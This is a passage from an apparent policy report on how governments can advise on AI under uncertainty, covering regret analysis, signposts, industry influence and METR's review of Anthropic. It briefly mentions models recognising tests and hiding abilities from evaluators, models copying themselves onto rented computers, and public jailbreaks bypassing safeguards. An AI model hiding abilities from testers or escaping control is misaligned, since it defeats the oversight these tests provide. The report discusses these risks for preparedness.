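A computer runs each option through hundreds or thousands of futures and finds those in which the leading option has high regret. The analysts look for what these futures have in common, redesign the option to cope with them, and run it again. Finally, they work out how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be for another option to be better.

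The book's test case was economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. A strict limit on emissions per unit of output looked robust until the search found a future in which cleaner growth cost poor countries about ten times as much as in the past, and the limit wrecked their economies. The team then relaxed the limit wherever it cost a region more than 1% of its output. The new policy did badly in only 51 of 2,278 futures. To prefer the best alternative, a policymaker would have to think each of those 51 nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. Their combined chance would then be about 18%, compared with 2% if all the futures were equally likely. Many people who couldn't give an exact probability could still say whether 18% seems far too high.

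Escape clauses and scheduled reviews often make a plan more robust than a better forecast would. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a Californian water agency whose 25-year plan missed its cost target in 120 of 200 simulated futures. When the analysts kept the same early investments but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and respond to any large gap, the number fell to about 30.

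### An invented example for AI

Nobody has a simulation of AI's effects on society that most experts would accept, so an adviser has to work with cruder figures. The ones below are invented. A government can wait, adopt an adaptive plan (train inspectors, require reports from companies, keep a bill ready) or introduce full licensing now. Costs are in billions of pounds and include damage from AI and benefits lost to regulation. Regret is in brackets.

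| Option | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (25) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Adaptive plan | 5 (5) | 15 (0) | 45 (15) | 15 |
| Act now | 25 (25) | 20 (5) | 30 (0) | 25 |

The statistician L. J. Savage proposed choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the adaptive plan. This rule requires no probability estimates, but choosing it is a judgement. A minister who cared only about the highest possible cost would act now, because acting now never costs more than 30.

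The adviser can also look for the probabilities at which the best choice changes. Suppose that progress can only slow or take off, and that the chance of take-off is *p*. The expected cost is 100*p* for waiting, 5 + 40*p* for the adaptive plan and 25 + 5*p* for acting now. Waiting is best when *p* is below 5/60, or about 8%, acting now is best when *p* is above 20/35, or about 57%, and the adaptive plan is best in between. Two experts who put the chance of take-off at 15% and 45% can therefore both recommend the adaptive plan.

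These thresholds depend on which futures the adviser considers. If the only possibilities are that progress continues or takes off, acting now becomes the cheapest option above a probability of 25%. The health department made a similar choice when it dropped the slow-progress scenarios from the GO-Science set. In this example, dropping them would alone more than halve the probability needed to justify the most expensive policy.

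Far-fetched futures are a worse problem for Savage's rule. Suppose a fourth future is added in which waiting costs 300, the adaptive plan 120 and acting now 60. The adaptive plan's largest regret rises to 60, so the rule now selects acting now, however unlikely the new future is. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that participants can manipulate the result by lying about how much weight they give each future. They therefore look for options with small regret in most futures, and show decision makers the futures where the regret is larger.

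### Pathways and signposts

An adaptive plan depends on knowing when to change it. Dutch water planners use a method called adaptive pathways. They map possible sequences of measures and work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough. Engineers can estimate the sea level at which a particular dike would fail, even though nobody knows when the sea will reach it. Planners then agree in advance on signposts, observable events that will trigger a review or a change of policy early enough to leave time to build the next defence.

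AI can advance a long way in the time a government needs to respond. Suppose a government worries about systems that can complete a month of skilled programming, about 170 hours, and needs two years to pass a law. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold in those two years, so work on the law should start when the length reaches about 16 hours. If it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold, and work should start at less than three hours. AI passed that point between August 2025, when GPT-5 could complete tasks of 2.3 hours, and February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours.

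Sarma and colleagues recommend different signposts for different policies. Safety measures should start as soon as a developer demonstrates a dangerous ability, even before release. Help for workers can wait until job losses are observed, but only if governments have already built the benefit and retraining systems, which takes years. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. They also suggest that planners revise any assumption of slow progress if AI completes several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

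But they caution against trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Such thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them. A signpost that requires officials to meet and reconsider is easier to defend, although officials can meet and still do nothing.

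### Planning for abilities instead of events

Capability-based planning prepares governments for crises without predicting which one will happen. Planners imagine many crises, work out what a government would have to be able to do in each, and invest in the abilities needed in many of them. Defence and homeland security departments have used it for years. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. The paper points out that influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. The confidential assessment behind the register also excludes new risks expected more than two years ahead, so it is likely to miss the AI risks that need the longest preparation.

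Their library has 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class, they tried to cover every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the harm. They chose scenarios for variety and ignored likelihood. An ability pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each ability in each scenario, the raters ask whether it applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

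The resulting grid can serve several strategies. A cautious government might want abilities that help in most scenarios and rarely backfire, while another might prepare only for the worst cases. In a pilot covering 13 of 65 abilities, getting institutions to mobilise and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every strategy. The exception was a strategy that counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright. Under that strategy, mobilisation qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model.

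The raters judged that governments could not improvise 12 of the 13 abilities. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitutes, so a government with only half of them might gain almost nothing. These results are suggestive at best, because the researchers did the rating themselves and at most two of them scored each ability. But governments can also start on the two leading abilities at little expense, for example by deciding this year which department would be in charge if a model copied itself onto rented computers.

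### Should scenarios come with likelihoods?

Forecasters object to scenarios without likelihoods, such as those from GO-Science, because users then supply their own probabilities, which nobody examines. A user may treat five scenarios as equally likely, or prepare for the middle one because it feels safe.

More data has resolved some of this uncertainty, although GO-Science claims that it cannot. The office retired its "AI Disappoints" scenario because evidence since 2023 had made that future unlikely. But ministers may have to decide before data can settle whether progress will take off.

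The OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, takes a similar line. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four trajectories:

- *Progress Stalls*: AI in 2030 stays near the level of 2025, does tasks that take people hours, and needs a lot of supervision.
- *Progress Slows*: it does clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days.
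- *Progress Continues*: it does many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, with people setting the direction and limits.
- *Progress Accelerates*: it matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and pursues broad goals that it can revise.

The last trajectory assumes that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes seven months, all the doublings together take 70 months, after which the formula gives an infinite task length. Such a formula can describe a few years of rapid progress, but it can't hold for long.

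Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their four scenarios and conclude that the evidence is too weak to discount any of them. Unlike GO-Science, they report what their experts expect. The nine interviewees expected performance in 2030 to match *Progress Slows* and *Progress Continues*, although all of them thought a wide range plausible. This is useful evidence of likelihood, but it comes from a small group. Yoshua Bengio was one of the nine, and the safety report he chairs drew on the OECD's scenarios, so a minister should not treat the two documents as independent.

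The OECD's evidence runs only to October 2025, and its lower trajectories are partly out of date. In programming, the strongest models often finish day-long tasks, so they have already passed *Progress Stalls* and reached roughly the level that *Progress Slows* describes for 2030. Both trajectories may still hold for robots and for work with people. Progress could also stop tomorrow, but at a higher level than the OECD describes. Giving all four trajectories equal weight in planning therefore ignores a year of evidence.

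A set of scenarios can favour some risks over others even when it gives no probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues admit that if nobody weights the scenarios, the choice of which to include implicitly weights them. They cite a set of 15 American national planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list of capabilities derived from it was also skewed towards terrorism. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, recommends immediate action on the most challenging scenarios because of their "increasing plausibility". This is a claim about likelihood, but readers cannot tell how strong it is.

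But a single number can also hide an assumption. Before the US Congress renewed a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. Lempert and colleagues recount that RAND's analysts varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about Congress.

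Advisers can avoid both mistakes by publishing probability thresholds along with the scenarios. GO-Science could tell departments that a policy is worth its cost only if they think *Take-Off* has more than, say, a one-in-ten chance, and then list the probabilities that several forecasting groups give it. This would be largely consistent with robust decision making, which allows probabilities late in an analysis, once only a few uncertainties still affect the choice.

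### How much evidence is enough?

Similar disagreements arise over when to regulate. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they require a very high standard of proof. They note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They want the first rules to produce evidence by making it easier for officials and researchers to identify and study risks. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also calls for "evidence-seeking" policy, because rules can adapt only if regulators have current information.

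The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took the opposite side in its essay *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. The firm invests in AI companies, but the worry about speculative rules does not depend on its interests. Sarma and colleagues say such rules could impose compliance bills that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot, hinder open-source models, and limit AI tools that defend against attacks. Officials tend to underestimate these effects because nobody can count the research that never happened. Sarma and colleagues also point out that an appeal to catastrophe, taken far enough, can justify almost any spending on precaution.

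In the invented example, each policy needs a different amount of evidence. If progress can only slow or take off, a 10% chance of take-off is enough to justify the adaptive plan but far too low to justify licensing. A call to wait for proof therefore makes more sense against an expensive law than against a reporting duty. But the critics' point about hidden costs matters a great deal. If the adaptive plan cost 10 more in every future, it would be the best option only when the chance of take-off was between about 25% and 29%.

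The example also shows what better evidence is worth. At a 30% chance of take-off, the adaptive plan has an expected cost of 17. A government that knew the future would wait if progress was going to slow and act now if it was going to take off, at an expected cost of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 30 = 9. Perfect information is worth at most 8, so real studies are worth less. Waiting for a study makes sense only if the delay costs less than the study is worth. Rules that produce evidence while the government waits reduce the cost of delay, which is the best argument for Casper and colleagues' approach.

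### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a middle course between acting now and waiting. A company or government agrees in advance to take a specified measure if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. For example, if a model can give novices substantial help in making a biological weapon, its developer will withhold it until safeguards pass an agreed test. Nobody has to predict when a model will gain such an ability. People who expect it next year can sign the same commitment as people who expect it never to happen, and the commitment will require little of the sceptics if they are right.

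Choosing the threshold is difficult because "substantial help" could mean that a novice finishes one laboratory step faster, or that a novice who would otherwise have failed completes the whole process. Mengesha and colleagues find that developers' published thresholds differ considerably and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. They note a similar problem in climate negotiations, where disagreement about where a danger point lies can block joint action. Competition also weakens voluntary promises. The third version of Anthropic's safety policy, from February 2026, makes any slowdown depend on whether rivals take measures that others can verify. Governments could enforce such commitments, but they would need staff, legal powers and a plan for responding when a company reports that its model has crossed a threshold.

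Measuring the trigger may be harder still, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Suppose the signpost in the invented example sometimes fails, and the government then pays the full cost of waiting on top of the 5 it spent on preparation. If the signpost fails in a share *m* of take-offs, the adaptive plan's average cost in that future rises from 45 to 45 + 60*m*, and its regret from 15 to 15 + 60*m*. Once *m* exceeds one in six, that regret is larger than the 25 for acting now, and the adaptive plan loses its advantage. An adviser who recommends waiting for a trigger should therefore be able to say how often the test would fail to detect the trigger. Testers can estimate this by training models to hide an ability and counting how often their tests miss it. The estimate could be too optimistic, because a model that learned to hide an ability without anyone intending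 it may do so in ways the testers did not think of.

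## How do advisers use industry's knowledge without depending on it?

A government that has promised to act when a model crosses a threshold needs to know when that happens. The developer's staff usually know first. They use a new model before its release, write most of the tests for dangerous abilities and decide which results to publish. Advisers need this knowledge, but the companies could gain or lose a lot of money depending on what the advisers conclude.

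### Who knows first

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls the institutions that could assess AI independently "embryonic". Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Leading developers also set their own risk thresholds and hold back models that exceed them.

Outsiders can misjudge an AI company's progress because they see only its released models. Mowshowitz concedes that, from Anthropic's released models alone, someone could argue that its pace in 2026 had not changed, apart from a single jump. Including the unreleased models makes that argument very hard to sustain and raises one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

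GO-Science acknowledged this gap in 2023 but also warned against trusting people in industry. Many of the experts who thought general AI was imminent had a commercial interest in it, and independent experts mostly could not see how the models worked. Companies needed to look powerful to attract investors and users, and the office thought this need was "highly likely to influence" what their staff said in public and in private.

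That warning was right about motives, but it would have been a poor guide to whose forecasts were more accurate. Several company insiders told the office that general AI was five to ten years away. The earliest of those dates is 2028, but events so far fit their forecast better than the view of the experts who thought general AI impossible. The superforecasters of 2022, who had much less at stake, underestimated AI progress more than the specialists did.

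A company with a stake in the outcome can still be right, so it is useful for advisers to ask how much they can learn from its claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser thinks there is a 20% chance that a breakthrough is near. If the company would announce that one is near 90% of the time when this is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the announcement should raise the adviser's estimate only to 27%. If the company has reason to keep quiet, and would admit that a breakthrough is near 30% of the time when this is true and 5% of the time when it is false, an admission should raise the estimate to 60%.

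Advisers therefore have to work out whether a company gains by overstating or understating its progress, and this can change. In 2023 a company mostly gained by making its models sound powerful. By 2026 some companies had tied their safety rules to how fast they were progressing, which gives them a reason to report less progress.

### Companies as witnesses

A committee can question a company in public, but the answers reflect what the company wants at the time, so the committee can't safely treat them as expert findings. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He had reasons to change his mind, since the administration had changed and Chinese competition had grown,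 but the models had also become more capable.

Company witnesses are more useful on facts that somebody can check later, such as which tests the company ran, when, and with what result. MPs on the business committee improved their chances of getting such facts by hearing from former employees first.

### Company staff as members

Company scientists who sit on an advisory panel can prevent technical mistakes, but they can also steer the panel's conclusions. Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity and had to disclose conflicts of interest before their appointment. They include Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce, and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business. Their presence did not stop the panel from warning that AI is concentrated in a small number of firms. But the list of members at the front of the panel's report gives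 each person's country and not their employer. It should give both, so that readers of the warning can see which signatories work for large technology companies.

Company staff had a much larger role on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired its 15 members, who included Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz of Oracle, and senior researchers from Microsoft and Google. In 2021 the commission urged the government to double its spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and his firms had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman, without disclosing them publicly. It found no sign that he had broken any rule, and Congress had wanted people from industry.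 The commissioners were right that AI would matter greatly to national power, but that doesn't show that $32 billion was the right sum, and several of them worked for companies that sell the computing such research needs.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology relies more heavily on industry. In March 2026 President Trump named 13 members, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Sergey Brin of Google and Larry Ellison of Oracle. The physicist John Martinis is the only one known mainly for academic research. The industry members know better than almost anyone what the next models will cost and do. But American law requires federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced in their members' points of view, and this council does not appear balanced on any question about regulating AI.

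The share of members who come from companies probably matters more than whether any do. On a panel of 40 with a handful of company scientists, the other members can use what those scientists know and still outvote them, but on a council made up mostly of executives and investors, the others are too few to do so.

### Government testers

Governments can also test models themselves. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked in most cases. They published this about four weeks after the model's release and cautioned that their time and resources had been limited.

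The tests provided first-hand evidence, which no witness can supply. But they depended on Anthropic's consent, and testing a finished model shows little about how fast the next ones are improving. Testers also move between the institutes and the companies. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the British institute, used to work at Google DeepMind, and Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. A government that banned such moves would lose many of the people able to do the job.

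### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at a leading developer so far. It examines whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined test scores for unreleased models, training data, headcount and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which companies sell model use. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety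 and capabilities.

METR mainly used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that other assumptions about how hard the tasks are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

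Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later jump, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Most of the team, but not all, settled on a doubling for well-specified tasks.

The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

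In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR had good reason to treat this as very weak evidence. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

Even so, the 12 and the 2 are compatible. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through more computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for total progress to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, so that output grows with the square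 root of each, tripling the output without extra computing power takes nine times the work.

Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because the easy ideas run out first. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If researchers' work counted for 70% instead of half, the estimate of nine would fall to about five. The match with the staff polls is encouraging but could therefore be a coincidence.

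### What Anthropic removed

METR controlled the method and the conclusions, and Anthropic could delete anything that was not already public. Anthropic deleted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in methods and details of what might slow the company down. The stated aim was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the deletions made them harder to check. METR could disclose where a deletion mattered, and it warned readers that they had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

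METR is funded by donations, but it is not entirely independent of AI companies. It uses tokens from several of them for its research and engineering, and it admits that it could lose access later if it criticises a company's deletions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set its own standard, that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it.

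METR's conduct is reassuring, though. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access that August. The terms also improved. Anthropic could review and edit METR's September summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, according to METR (2026), but in November it could only delete text.

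The November work also produced evidence that Anthropic had understated its progress. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Cotra reports, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, and in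 an amended S-1 on 10 November Anthropic said it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

An adviser who read only the public August report would have told ministers that the threshold was some way off. The report's wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out how close the number was to the threshold and how uncertain it was.

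### Google DeepMind's steady line

In the same autumn, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's index of capabilities rose at a steady rate, though its newest model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

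Weeks later, the lab's head gave a different impression. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) describes a Financial Times report in which Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a significant factor in the lab's recent advances and faster releases.

Both statements could be true. If good ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. AI could be supplying that extra effort, and so matter a great deal, while the index keeps rising in a straight line with no speed-up. Alternatively, the lab's progress may have changed between the two statements, or the company may describe itself differently in a safety assessment than in a newspaper that investors read.

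The contrast with Anthropic is partly real, perhaps because the companies organised their research differently. Part of it may come from measurement, since METR compared Anthropic's progress with a period that may have been unusually slow for the company. The evidence also differs in quality, because an outside team with access to internal data produced the Anthropic estimate, while Google DeepMind assessed itself.

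An adviser could tell a minister that at least one leading developer has probably sped up, by somewhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and that AI is probably the main reason. The two reports don't support the claim that the whole industry has doubled its pace. That limitation hardly matters when preparing for dangerous models, because one fast developer could build one, but it matters a lot for an economic forecast. The obvious next step is to ask Google DeepMind for the same outside review.

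### How companies influence policy

Regulatory capture means that a body meant to serve the public ends up serving the industry it oversees. It comes more often from dependence than from bribery, which is rare. Officials get their facts from the industry, hope to work in it, or come to see problems as its staff do.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking what capture would look like, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. The interviewees worried most about weak rules, no rules, or rules that favour some goals too heavily over others. When asked how companies influence policy, 15 named agenda-setting (influence over which questions get attention), 13 named advocacy, 10 named influence over academics, and 9 named control of information.

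The method records the beliefs of only 17 informed people. It can't show that any particular law would have been different without the lobbying. Documents can provide stronger evidence of influence. In June 2023 *Time* published a paper that OpenAI had sent European officials the previous year, arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system under the EU's planned AI Act. The draft that the European Parliament approved did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same position, and some legislators may have agreed for their own reasons.

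Industry's influence on science advisers is hardest to notice when it shapes which risks they consider, because nobody tests for a risk that was left off the agenda. A false claim about a model is easier to catch, since testing may expose it.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Cost in speed or expertise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | Almost none | Readers have to work out how much the interest matters |
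| Recusal | The panel loses its best-informed member on the subject that member knows best | Unworkable if most members have the same interest |
| Legal powers to obtain information | Months or years to pass a law, then arguments about its scope | Officials have to know what to ask for |
| In-house testers | Years to recruit, at salaries that compete with the companies' | Staff leave, and companies decide what to show unless a law compels them |
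| Paid independent experts | Weeks or months per review, and few people have the skill | Without a legal right of access, the company can refuse or delete |

Disclosure takes so little effort that advisory bodies have little excuse for omitting it. The US National Academies publish the names of proposed committee members and give the public 20 days to comment before confirming them, which delays a study very little. Recusal works for narrow questions, such as whether one company's model passed a test, but works badly for broad ones, because a specialist on language models has some stake in nearly every question about them.

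Independent reviews need few staff. A review that takes two and a half people 11 weeks uses about 28 weeks of one person's work. Reviewing five leading developers twice a year at that rate would take about six full-time people, fewer than many government offices assign to a single policy. The difficulty is finding skilled reviewers and getting developers to give them access. Governments should probably pay for these reviews themselves, because an evaluator that relies on donations and free tokens is less able to withstand a company's displeasure.

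Governments can use legal powers to secure access, and the European Union already has some. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies that refuse. METR gives the Commission's AI Office technical help, so the office can combine its legal powers with outside expertise. In the United States, Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

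A subpoena would be slow and hostile, and a simpler step might achieve most of the same result. A chief scientific adviser could read METR's full version under a duty of secrecy, as advisers already do with intelligence, and then state publicly whether the deleted evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic's reason for the deletions was that rivals could learn from the material. That is a reason to keep it from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from an adviser bound to secrecy. The group of readers would have to be small, because governments leak and rival companies have staff on some of their advisory bodies. Outsiders would still have to trust someone's judgment, but it would be the judgment of an official whose access to models and tokens does not depend on the company.

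## How do advisers put uncertainty into words, and how do readers take it?

An adviser who has read a company's private evidence, or pooled the estimates of forty experts, still has to describe the result to a minister in a sentence or two. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have official vocabularies for expressing uncertainty. The AI panels mostly use ordinary words, and readers disagree a great deal about how much uncertainty those words express.

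### Two official scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) separates likelihood, which is how probable something is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence is. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence is not a probability. An adviser can give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads with very high confidence, but might give a 50% chance that next year's best model will pass some new test with only low confidence, because one early result could move the figure to 90%.

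The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets standards for British government analysts. Its *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains a "probability yardstick" of seven terms and a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence. The confidence rating also indicates how easily the judgement might change.

| IPCC likelihood | Probability | UK yardstick | Probability (approximate) |
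|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Remote chance | 0–5% |

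The IPCC scale and the British yardstick use some of the same words for different probabilities. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an author can correctly call both a 1% chance and a 30% chance "unlikely". On the British yardstick, "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, and 1% is a "remote chance". The yardstick also makes few distinctions among low probabilities, where many estimates of extreme AI risk fall. The two groups in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% and 3%, an eightfold difference, but a British analyst would call both a "remote chance".

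The bigger difference between the IPCC and British analysts is how they handle thin evidence. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the IPCC tells its authors to say so and give no probability. They also shouldn't write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, because the phrase claims a probability of 33% to 66%. British analysts give a probability anyway and attach a low confidence rating. Their approach seems better suited to AI, since a minister who has to decide this year gets a rough estimate as well as a warning. But the IPCC's approach stops people from quoting a figure based on very little evidence.

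Even trained authors struggle with these schemes. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes that critics found that authors applied the IPCC's scheme inconsistently and that the distinction between its scales was unclear. It adds that the IPCC had not updated the scheme since 2010.

Neither international AI panel uses such a scale in its summary. Bengio and colleagues call their three courses for AI up to 2030 "plausible", and write that AI adoption across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely" remains below 10%. In an IPCC report, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, but here readers have to guess what it means. The UN panel, whose text was the minimum its members could agree on, warned that AI "may" lead to catastrophic outcomes, which would be true whether the chance was 0.1% or 80%.

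### What readers take "likely" to mean

Readers interpret even common words differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, gives the example of one person who takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. Professionals also interpret these words differently from the official tables. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a Scottish study from 2025, 19 avalanche forecasters put "likely" at about 48% and 112 users of the forecasts put it at about 50%, with a wide spread in both groups.

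David Budescu and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on how readers interpret the IPCC's terms, one of them in 24 countries. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which the European Food Safety Authority wrote for its own scientists, summarises these experiments. The probabilities readers gave for the terms matched the IPCC's table poorly. Their ranges for different terms overlapped, and some readers put the terms in the wrong order. Readers also underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones.

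Readers can greatly overestimate a risk described in words. European medicine leaflets use "rare" for a side effect that occurs in at most 1 patient in 1,000. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Those who read the word "rare" put the risk at 18% on average, and those who read the equivalent number put it at 2.1%. For "common", the figures were 34.2% and 8.1%. Giving patients the number removed most of the error, though their estimates were still inaccurate. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, which pools many studies, finds that people on average take "rare" to mean 10%.

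Printing a conversion table in a report is a weak remedy, since Budescu's group found that access to the table reduced the inconsistency only slightly. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four formats on 924 people, using the terms of American intelligence analysts. Participants either saw the numerical range in brackets beside the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", could click for the table, could hover over the word to see the range, or got no help. Only the brackets made a substantial difference, with readers' interpretations matching the official meaning 66% of the time, compared with 32% without help. The brackets add only a few characters per sentence, so it is hard to see why any official report would leave them out.

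### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many officials fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with 4,249 people in four online experiments and 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. One group saw only the figure, a second also saw a range, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The range lowered trust by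 a *d* of 0.17, too small to distinguish from chance, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.75, which is large for this kind of study. Trust in the people who wrote the report fell only with the vague sentence (*d* = 0.28), and that effect did not appear in the second experiment.

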